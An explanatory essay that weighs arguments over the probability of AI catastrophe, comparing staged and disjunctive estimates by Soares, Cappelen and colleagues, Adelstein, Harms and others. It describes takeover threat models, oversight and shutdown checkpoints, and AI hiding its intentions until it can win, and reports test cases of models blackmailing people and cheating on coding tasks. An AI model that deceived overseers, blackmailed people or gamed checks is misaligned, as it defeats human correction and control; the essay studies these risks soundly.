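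Barnett and colleagues nevertheless state the book's thesis in two sentences, which contain four premises: developers will train future AIs by methods like today's, those methods will produce preferences very different from human ones, the AIs will become more powerful than people, and they will then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. This chain is fairly short, and most of the "abstract reasoning" that Barnett and colleagues dislike goes into defending the premise about preferences.

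They object mainly that no observation seems able to count against that premise. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, find it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison leaves out the training, since nobody has repeatedly adjusted the colleague's brain until he seemed harmless. Still, if good behaviour is such weak evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares need to say what evidence would change their minds.

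The book's supporting material does include evidence of "alien drives", such as AI models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and all too human. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this missed the danger, because a human who became superintelligent might also cause disaster by pursuing selfish ends. If that is right, the argument doesn't require an AI's preferences to be alien, only that they conflict badly enough with everyone else's. Barnett and colleagues have a partial answer. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should presumably accept AIs that are morally similar to them.

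Some critics who are worried about superintelligence think the book adds assumptions it does not need. Clara Collier, who reviewed it for Asterisk, says it relies on a fast takeoff, a rapid, sharp rise in AI ability from below human level to far above it, and gives the idea two sentences in its introduction. The book says humanity "only gets one shot" at aligning a superintelligence, but Collier replies that people will get more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is quite fast. She says the book also assumes, without stating it, that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that studying present systems can teach people nothing about that AI.

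Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review by saying that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. In an online appendix to the book, he and Soares use an analogy about enslaving dragons to argue that slow progress would not save people. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, once they are mature they will act together to roast their owner. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how the speed of a dragon's growth affects its safety, because there are no dragons. The analogy does show how the argument could work without a sudden jump, since AIs could cooperate while they are weak and stop when they no longer need to. But the argument then needs a different premise, that people will fail to notice or correct the problem during the years when the AIs are growing stronger.

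Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and the discussion beneath his post narrowed the dispute. Collier had attributed to the book a belief in "FOOM", an uncontrollable explosion in which an AI keeps improving itself. She admitted that she had chosen the most extreme of several related ideas and that her wording was inaccurate. She still held that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AI with general human-level ability differs radically from the systems before it. But she allowed that the book's case is "maybe plausible" without such a break, a line Harms said he really liked. On this view, the argument for near-certain doom needs the break, but someone who believes only in a substantial chance of catastrophe can give it up.

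Collier makes a similar point about another of the book's premises, that developers "grow" AI systems through training rather than design them by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares use this premise to explain why AI will have strange values. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. Collier sees this as a sign that evidence makes little difference to Yudkowsky's views. It also means that the conclusion does not need the premise, so a critic who counts "AI is grown" as a required step overstates how many steps the argument has.

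### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out the argument for catastrophe in a form that leaves less room for disputes about hidden premises. It has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these is false, and the paper describes four ways in which that could happen:

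- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI does not destroy humanity because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction requires all four to fail. The authors multiply the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that the ban fails given that the plateau has, then by the chances that alignment and oversight fail, each given the earlier failures. This is the chain rule, which does not assume that the four are independent. The authors consider a period of a few thousand years. Destruction includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI that governs humanity and leaves people free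 in their private lives.

The table shows four of the cases they work out, with Hanania's objections sorted into the same scheme. Each figure is the chance that a way of surviving succeeds if those above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | "Alignment fan" | Hanania's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 68% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
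| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 57% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6% | 66% | 22% | 12% |

If catastrophe requires four failures, its probability depends on how likely each one is. It is 0.01% if each failure has a 10% chance, 6% if each has a 50% chance, and 66% if each has a 90% chance. A sceptic who points out that four things must all go wrong has therefore said very little about the risk unless they also explain why at least one of them is unlikely.

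The last column shows that Hanania's 12% depends heavily on the chance of a technical plateau. Stagnation, diminishing returns and the doubts about intelligence are all reasons to expect one, and together they make it 68% likely. He does not mention a ban. Someone who accepted all his other figures but was sure that AI would become extremely powerful would put the risk at 38%, or at 51% after removing the overlap between trivial alignment and AI that seeks power only when programmed to. Cappelen and his co-authors also point out that a plateau below superintelligence might not prevent catastrophe, because millions of AIs with roughly human ability could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

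Cappelen and colleagues use the scheme to argue that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight would need more than a 75% chance of success between them to keep the total risk below 5%. They think each way of surviving faces serious difficulties: companies are investing heavily in AI and it keeps improving, a ban would need the agreement of countries that are racing one another, powerful AIs may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to be almost perfectly reliable for a very long time. They consider it unreasonable to give each one a 90% chance of success. Their 5% figure depends on this judgement as well as on the arithmetic.

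Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the judgement about alignment. He writes that nation states have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. He adds that an AI might find power useful for almost any goal and still not put it above everything else, just as a father wants resources to care for his children without always wanting more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their strength is comparable, and that people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. They also say they never called alignment extremely unlikely to succeed. Svarc's objection still affects the total risk, which would be 1.25% if alignment had a 90% chance of success and the other three had 50% each.

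Even "50% each" is less neutral than it seems. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be aligned AI, which people will not have if alignment has failed. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on such tools, that chance falls from 50% to 25% when alignment fails, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that their figure for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed. But someone who picks 50% because they have no idea what to expect has probably not taken that into account. Grossi also suggests that a failed attempt at a ban might weaken oversight, because researchers would have lost years they could have spent learning to control AI.

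The total also depends on whether the list is complete. Hanania assumed that further objections would lower his estimate, and Grossi shows how much such an assumption can change the result. Adding one unspecified way to survive, with a 50% chance, halves the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. Replacing it with four separate ways, each with a 50% chance, lowers the figure to 0.4%. The figure changes this much without anyone learning anything new about AI, which leads Grossi to doubt that anyone can give a sensible number or even a range.

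Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, is more hopeful, concluding that two kinds of argument used together would narrow the range of risk estimates. Multiplying the chances that each way to survive fails gives an upper bound on the risk, because the list of ways may be incomplete. Estimating the chance of one particular route to disaster gives a lower bound, because there may be other routes. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. Dung also rejects treating either side's view as the default. Hanania puts the burden of proof on people who predict disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues put it on the sceptics, but Dung thinks both sides need strong arguments before they can be confident.

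Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. If he does stay away, the reason will probably be on the list. However, people know from experience why guests miss parties, and they have no experience of surviving superintelligence. The authors are willing to add one way of surviving that Dung thought they had neglected, in which many powerful AIs keep one another in check. If it had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

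## The charge against low concern: survival needs every step to go well

In 2022 Nate Soares kept meeting people who mistakenly thought he expected humanity to "walk a tightrope, traverse an obstacle course, and thread a needle" on its way to catastrophe, and who wondered how he could be so confident. He answered that year in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival is the narrow target and missing it means ruin. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Soares put the chance that misaligned AGI ruins humanity within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

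### Fifteen things that must go right

Soares lists about fifteen conditions for survival in three groups, and adds that the list is incomplete:

- The state of the world: some way must exist to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer needs enough time to build, align and use the system, which probably means a lead of several years or rivals who are all very cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
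- The research: alignment researchers must have a central influence on how AGI develops, work productively, and notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The problems must allow many people to work in parallel, or else the researchers need a lot of time. They must also do much of the work before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off from deploying a misaligned one.
- The developer: its staff must care about alignment in the right way, notice warning signs, and tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. They must not split into rival groups or leak the technology, and they must also keep the insights behind it secret.

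He gives no probability for any single condition. With a list this long, a person could be fairly hopeful about each item and still expect disaster. If fifteen independent conditions each had an 86% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about 10% of the time.

Soares does not multiply the probabilities, however, because he thinks the conditions are correlated. A world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of becoming very competent about AI, and each condition has a 98% chance of being met if it does and a 50% chance if it does not. The chance of survival is then about 7%, whereas multiplying the fifteen overall probabilities would give about 0.01%. Doubling the list to thirty conditions would lower the 7% only to about 5%.

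The length of the list therefore matters much less than the chance that people will be competent. Someone who accepted the example's other figures but gave competence a 50% chance would put survival at 37%. Soares himself writes that his argument would collapse if humanity were about to become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

His main evidence against that is the US government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private testing, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and telling citizens not to use such equipment. He concludes that a minor AI disaster would not make people respond sensibly either. But people also developed effective vaccines in under a year, so the pandemic is mixed evidence about how people respond to a danger they can see.

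Soares also concedes that some conditions can make up for others. A good enough technical solution might save a badly run team or make international coordination unnecessary. Keeping insights secret matters mostly because it might give a developer three years to work on alignment instead of six months, so this condition partly overlaps with the one about time. Anyone who gave all fifteen conditions separate probabilities would count some difficulties twice.

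### Several advantages, each enough alone

Under Soares's post, a commenter called titotal objected that Soares treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but did not list this among his assumptions. Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He said that most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took about 72 hours to get beyond what people had worked out in 2,500 years.

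Bensinger developed this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by MIRI. He argues that an AI able to match human scientists across the hard sciences would overtake them almost at once. It might think faster, be better at mathematics, run on more hardware or improve that hardware, and by his account any one of these advantages would be enough. AI would stay near human level long enough for people to adapt only if all of these advantages were missing or weak.

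This is a real disjunction, but it starts from a system that already matches human scientists. Computers have been faster than people at arithmetic for generations without replacing physicists. Progress in Go may also have been unusually quick, since chess programs took about forty years to get from playing a reasonable game to beating every human. Even if Bensinger is right about science, titotal's missing premise also requires that a system better at science than people could defeat them while they try to prevent it.

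Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour interview of Yudkowsky. Patel kept calling the prediction of extinction "wild". Rabuck thought Patel saw extinction as something that would happen only if every step went wrong, while Yudkowsky saw survival as something that would happen only if every step went right. Each therefore believed the other was making the extraordinary claim.

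Bensinger uses the long list of conditions to explain how a high estimate of the risk could be reasonable, but he does not think the list alone shows that the risk is high. NASA usually succeeds in launching rockets, he writes, although many things have to go right at once. He thinks the actual estimate should depend on the evidence about each difficulty.

### Necessary or sufficient

Hanania treated each of his objections as enough to guarantee survival by itself, while Soares treats his conditions as more or less necessary for survival. If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 94% if any one is enough (1 − 0.5⁴) and 6% if all four are needed (0.5⁴).

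Correlation brings the two answers closer together. The middle row of the table assumes a 50% chance that people are competent. Each condition has a 90% chance of holding if they are and a 10% chance if they are not.

| Four conditions, each with a 50% chance | Survival if one is enough | Survival if all four are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 6% |
| Linked by human competence | 67% | 33% |
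| All hold or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

Hanania and Soares mostly list different things, so both could be right about the logic. Hanania mostly lists possible facts that would remove the danger, such as intelligence bringing only small advantages. Soares assumes there is "an actual alignment problem to face" and lists what people would then have to do about it.

Soares's overall estimate can stay above 90% only if he gives a combined chance of less than 10% to all the ways humanity might never face the problem. He mentions one, that people learn to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, and he is pessimistic about it. Most of the gap between Hanania's 12% and Soares's 90% comes from disagreement about whether the danger is real and close, which can't be resolved from either list.

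*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a partial defence of confident predictions of doom, argues that a high estimate of the risk needs only two premises: that extinction is the default result of getting superhuman AI wrong, and that people are not prepared. A commenter replied that the real doubts come earlier. With a bomb, for example, perhaps nobody can make the explosive, or it would not react if they did. Similarly, superhuman AI may be impossible, or very easy to align. Even if people are unprepared, these doubts lower the chance that they will need to be prepared.

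### Alignment, oversight, a halt and limits on power

A halt to development comes closest to being sufficient, because if nobody ever builds an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, nobody has to align or oversee one. Soares's 2022 list does not include a permanent ban, because it treats survival as something a developer achieves with AGI, but MIRI now campaigns for a ban. *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023) estimates a 90% chance of doom if AGI arrives, but is "reasonably optimistic" that people can simply stop building it. Every country and company able to build such systems would have to comply with a halt for as long as the danger lasted. A temporary halt would give people more time to work on alignment, but they would still have to solve it.

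Alignment is enough to prevent a catastrophe only if it covers every AI that could cause one, or if the aligned AIs can restrain the others. The people in charge must also not use an obedient AI to cause one themselves. Alignment isn't strictly necessary, because a lasting halt to AI development would make it irrelevant.

Developers can use several alignment techniques at once, in the hope that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a single technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they fail in exactly the same circumstances, which would make the single technique safer.

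To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easiest to apply share almost all their weaknesses. They train a model on people's or other AI systems' judgements of its answers, so all of them may fail if the model pretends to be aligned during training or its answers become too hard to judge. Six of the seven techniques are at risk if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

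Dung and Mai found one more promising pair of techniques, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose deception. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Each technique is strong where the other is weak, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading system. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on judgement more than experiment, but it gives a concrete reason to doubt any calculation that assumes alignment techniques fail independently.

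Either human oversight or limits on an AI's power may be enough to prevent a catastrophe from a system that people can outwit. Somebody could notice what it is doing and switch it off, or it might be unable to do much harm without access to weapons or laboratories. The two safeguards would probably fail together against a superintelligence, because the abilities that helped it hide its plans would also help it get around the limits.

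The four safeguards are therefore closer to alternatives than to a list of requirements, but each has several requirements of its own. Suppose each safeguard needs three independent things to go right, and each of those has a 50% chance. Any one safeguard then has a 12.5% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 41%. If survival needed all twelve things to go right, its chance would be 0.02%, and if any one of them were enough, it would be 99.98%. If the safeguards tend to fail together, the chance that at least one works falls from 41% towards 12.5%.

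### Popular reasons for dismissing the risk

Many people who dismiss the danger make no such calculation. In his *Book Review*, Alexander lists arguments he has heard instead, and most of them need a further premise that is hard to defend. Some people cite a mathematical result that supposedly proves true intelligence impossible, but they would have to explain why it does not also rule out human intelligence. Others say that nothing has ever destroyed humanity, so nothing will, and then worry about global warming or falling birth rates. Still others demand a precise model of when and why disaster would strike, but have none for their own fear that AI will entrench bias.

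The arguments Alexander criticises here are easy to rebut, but he also describes a more sensible habit that may lie behind them. Most people cannot investigate every alleged catastrophe, so they wait for firmer evidence before changing everything. This served them well when overpopulation was predicted to be disastrous, a fear that led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people and could have led to far worse. But the habit failed them in early 2020, when experts gave reassurances about COVID-19 until it had spread. As an argument about AI, it depends on the premise that firmer evidence will arrive while people can still act on it.

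Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out three arguments from the popular press as numbered premises. One, the distraction argument, is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today, because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies and politicians towards the future.

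The paper finds little evidence for this. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and points out that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing a bill about catastrophic risk. Even if the argument were sound, its conclusion would be about attention. It would support low concern only with the extra premise that the future danger is small, which is the point in dispute.

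The argument from human frailty starts from the claim that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor foresight. The conclusion is that people need not spend much on studying an AI takeover, because they already have good reasons to reduce those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still create something dangerous together. A defender could call that lack of coordination a failing too, but then every technological disaster would count as human frailty and the claim would give no guidance.

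Soares would agree that human failings are the root of the danger, and that is why he expects ruin. The argument from frailty is reassuring only if we also assume that people will overcome enough of their failings in time.

The third argument is about checkpoints, points at which people could still intervene. Pinker says the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious users.) Other critics add that AI would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that governments could keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.

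Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would help once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. These abilities follow fairly easily from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect far beyond people's in virtually every domain, including persuasion. Their argument is weaker for dangerous systems that fall well short of superintelligence, and people may encounter those first.

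They find the earlier checkpoint, not building superintelligence at all, more promising. But developers would have to recognise that their next system was dangerous, and their competitors would have to stop as well. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory paused. Compliance was voluntary and no disaster had occurred, so the outcome is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a law, or governments to a narrowly avoided catastrophe.

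The checkpoint argument also shows only that people are able to prevent catastrophe, which Soares does not deny. Low concern requires the further claim that they probably will prevent it, at one checkpoint or another.

### Would each failure be fatal?

The high-concern case needs extra premises too. *P(doom|AGI) is high* argues that alignment has four unsolved parts, that progress on one leaves the others unsolved, and that developers must close every loophole once AI is superhuman. It concludes that doom is the default, and it offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the risk is 10% or less.

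A commenter asked what the alternative routes to doom were supposed to be. The commenter considered a claim, adapted from Soares, that humanity is doomed if it has less than twenty years to prepare for AGI, if alignment is not "pretty easy", or if researchers do not approach it competently. These are real alternatives only if each makes doom likely even when the other two turn out well. But if alignment is fairly easy and competent people are working on it, it is not obvious why having less than twenty years would be fatal. Defending that claim takes a series of assumptions about how AI will behave, so the commenter called the result a conjunctive case for the disjunctive case for doom.

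Suppose each of the three misfortunes has an independent 50% chance of happening. If any one of them is enough to cause doom, the risk is 87.5%. If one alone brings a 20% chance of doom, two bring 50% and all three bring 90%, the risk is 37.5%. The commenter's demand thus greatly affects the estimate, and listing unsolved problems does not meet it.

The author replied that people might have only two years, and that obviously nobody had come close to solving any of the four parts. Having two years is more alarming than having twenty, but a problem that nobody has solved yet may still be solved in time. The reply also does not show that failure on one part would be fatal if the others succeeded. The commenter acknowledged that nobody had a detailed technical argument for a risk above 10% either.

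Another defense of doom as the default is that most possible futures contain no people. In a conversation that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky suggests that the less someone trusts arguments about the future, the more they should expect the Solar System to end up in a random arrangement, and almost none of those arrangements include humans. He offers this as an aid to intuition and says it is not a fully valid argument.

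*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a criticism of MIRI's online introduction to the danger, shows how such reasoning can go wrong. Its author imagines meeting a stranger whose number of children can be stored as a 32-bit whole number. Almost all such numbers are above a million, but the stranger probably does not have a million children. Counting the bad outcomes doesn't show how likely one is unless the outcomes are about equally likely.

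Bensinger gives a reason to think AI resembles a random draw. He argues that most plans that could achieve something extremely difficult would involve seizing resources and removing threats, and that current training methods produce systems closer to random planners than to human ones. His case depends on the second claim, which is about training, so counting possible plans cannot support it.

### Faults that people can repair

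Soares thinks survival requires researchers to notice every lethal problem well in advance. Barnett and colleagues instead expect engineers to fix faults over successive versions, as they did with cars and planes.

Suppose each of fifteen independent conditions has an 80% chance of holding at the first attempt. If survival requires all of them to hold from the start, the chance of survival is 3.5%. If people catch and repair half of the failures before they become fatal, the chance rises to 21%, and if they repair nine in ten, it rises to 74%. So a person can accept Soares's list, take a fairly gloomy view of each item, and still expect to survive.

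This works only for faults that appear while people can still correct them. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the worst ones to appear when AI is strong enough to win. In a discussion of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky argued that many things would change at once between the systems people can safely test and those that could kill them, and that researchers would not foresee every change. A critic replied that a difference between the test and the real thing is not enough to predict failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic said Yudkowsky would have to show which differences matter, but agreed that one could be serious, because an AI deliberately hiding its intentions might behave well until it could win.

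The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by a former colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, identifies a missing step in their 2025 book. The reviewer is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after people have lived with powerful AI for years and grown used to seeing it misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares need the premise that none of this would make enough difference to stop everyone from dying, and the reviewer says the book has almost nothing about it. The reviewer would accept a weaker thesis, that survival is uncertain and AI companies are not on course to justify confidence in their safety.

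The same complaint came up in comments on *The Problem*. One commenter thought that three years of AI at about human level would make a takeover roughly a third as likely, because people could study such systems and use them for alignment research. A contributor to *The Problem* answered that the hopes for that period, such as a breakthrough in understanding AI's inner workings or a last-minute pause, were all unlikely to work out and would probably fail together, so having many of them was little comfort.

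Another commenter argued from a single route to survival. He gave about a 60% chance that AI systems would not secretly work against people until some time after they had surpassed the best human experts. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also use those systems to finish the work on alignment. If the 35% estimate is right and nothing else goes wrong afterwards, the risk of catastrophe is at most about 65%.

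## The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse

Almost any claim can look unlikely if someone splits it into enough steps and gives each one a middling probability. Yudkowsky named this mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016, having previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, and he thinks people who have learned to avoid it are easily impressed when someone multiplies many probabilities together.

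Yudkowsky describes three errors that usually occur together:

- People do not update enough. The probability of each later stage should be the probability in a world where all the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who know this tend to get it wrong, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.
- People forget other routes. There may be more than one way to reach a stage, in which case some of the listed steps are optional.
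- People favour middling probabilities. Ten stages at 70% each give less than 3%, and someone who wants the claim to look false will be tempted to list more stages.

### Silver's six stages of doom

His main example is an estimate by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, when Trump was leading the polls, Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". *Multiple stage fallacy*, another account of the idea, lists Silver's stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

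By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. By Silver's figures, he had at most a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suggests that this meant something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. He points out how overconfident those two figures would have sounded without a market to support them.

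A simple model shows how 50% could have been a sensible estimate for each stage even though 2% was far too low for all six. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage. As of August, his chance of surviving any one stage is 50%, but his chance of surviving all six is 11%, because a candidate who keeps surviving is probably a strong one. If he survives four stages, the chance that he is strong rises to 86%, and his chance of surviving the last two is 72%, close to the market price.

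Trump's victory does not prove that the 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty, but it is evidence against the forecast. The victory was about seven times as likely under the model with strong and weak candidates as under six independent coin tosses, so someone who had thought the two models equally plausible should now give the first a probability of 88%. That figure is too high if Yudkowsky picked the example because the forecast had failed, and he admits that he saw the article too late to disagree in advance. Among a hundred sound forecasts of 2%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the events happens, and anyone looking for a failed forecast could pick that one.

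The March price is better evidence than Trump's victory, because it bears directly on what Silver should have expected once Trump had survived four stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* makes the same distinction. It says that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, and that the more likely error was assuming Trump would still have no better than even odds at each remaining stage after passing the earlier ones.

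We can also test the method without knowing who won. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) points out that all 17 of the original candidates had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in the early states and collect delegates. If each of them had a 50% chance at each of six stages, their chances of winning would add up to only about 27%. Somebody had to win, so 50% per stage cannot be right for everyone. An equal share would have been 6% each, and Trump was ahead in the polls. Silver could still have replied that 50% was right for Trump, whom he considered unusually weak, and that some of Trump's rivals deserved much more.

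Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also doubt that losing any one stage would have ended Trump's campaign. The last stage was no obstacle, because he won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention.

Silver's verdict was mixed. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he added a note to the article in December 2015 saying that Trump's hardest hurdles were still to come, and wrote after the race that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". The Washington Times (2016) reported that he told CNN in May 2016 it had been fair to be sceptical early on, though it gives his initial estimate as 5%. A rival forecaster, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, thought it became possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. If so, the December note was a worse mistake than the August estimate, because Silver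 had several more months of evidence by then.

### Five stages and 2.6%

Matthew Adelstein, the reviewer who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, is a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He lists five ways humanity might avoid being killed or disempowered, and each has to fail before the next one matters.

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance it works if the earlier ones fail | Risk that remains |
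|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough by default | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy. "I don't think I'm committing it here," he wrote, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier escapes having failed. He thinks his case differs from Silver's because a Trump who had survived three stages would very probably survive the rest, whereas an AI that is misaligned and has given no warning is still far from guaranteed to kill everyone. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities an argument depends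 on.

Harms, the MIRI researcher who defended the 2025 book against Collier, replied to Adelstein at length. He agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Adelstein avoids the most obvious errors. But he argues that someone can intend to assume the earlier failures and still not take them seriously enough, and he accuses Adelstein of making all three errors that Yudkowsky described.

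Adelstein wrote that "if we take the outside view on each step", many steps in the argument for doom are quite uncertain. The outside view means judging a case by what usually happens in similar cases, without relying on its details. Harms answers with a parody in which humanity, to survive the next hundred years, must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. He imagines reaching 2093, knowing nothing about that year, and deciding that a 99% chance of survival "feels like a reasonable outside view". A risk of 1% a year for a century gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

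The parody shows that a default figure for each step can make catastrophe look likely as easily as unlikely. To estimate the risk in 2093 properly, Harms would have to picture a world that had already survived for 67 years and had probably learned to live with superintelligence or do without it. If the risk started at 1% a year and fell by a tenth every year, the total for the century would be just under 10%.

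A more specific complaint is that Adelstein counts some reasons for hope twice. His second stage relies largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers. The third stage applies only if that has failed, yet one of his reasons for optimism there is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which is equivalent to giving each a 70% chance. The result would be the same, but it would be clearer how likely Adelstein thinks alignment is to succeed.

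Double counting can make a large difference. If the failure of ordinary training showed that alignment was harder than Adelstein had thought, and better methods therefore had only a 35% chance of working, the final risk would rise from 2.6% to 5.6%. If it also halved his chances that the last two stages would prevent catastrophe, perhaps because an AI that had defeated every alignment method would be good at hiding and hard to stop, the risk would be 11%. That is about four times his original figure, with his 70% for ordinary training unchanged.

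A commenter on the LessWrong version of the reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objected that Adelstein had used "RLHF" loosely, to mean the best alignment methods developers now use. Harms conceded that his criticism of the second stage had been too narrow, although another commenter thought Adelstein's usage was inconsistent. This broader meaning makes 70% easier to defend at the second stage but harder at the third, because fewer methods remain to help if the second stage fails.

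Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if most others were aligned, or people might gradually lose control through economic competition without any AI attacking them. There may be other routes that nobody has thought of. Adelstein had already estimated the risk from misuse separately, at about 8%. If that doesn't overlap with the 2.6%, his total is over 10%. The five stages were meant to cover only misalignment, so leaving out misuse is a problem only if readers take 2.6% as his whole p(doom).

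### When the critic adds stages

Harms criticizes Adelstein's staged estimate, but he starts making one himself when he discusses the fourth stage. He writes that for a shutdown to save humanity, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He cites Adelstein's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all succeeding, and calls the 60% estimate "insanely overconfident".

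A 60% chance requires an average of about 90% for each of the five steps, given the ones before it. Estimates that high would be bold if the steps were unrelated, but an AI that did something terrible enough to unite governments would also give them a strong reason to keep the ban in place. And if people caught the AI early, they might win just by switching off some computers. Harms may still be right that 60% is too high, but his argument that governments would respond to a disaster by starting their own AI projects supports his doubt much better than the multiplication does.

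A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the case for doom is mostly a conjunction, so the case against it must be a disjunction. This follows from De Morgan's laws, but it does not answer Harms, because even though survival in Adelstein's scheme needs only one of five escapes, one of those escapes may itself need five things to go right.

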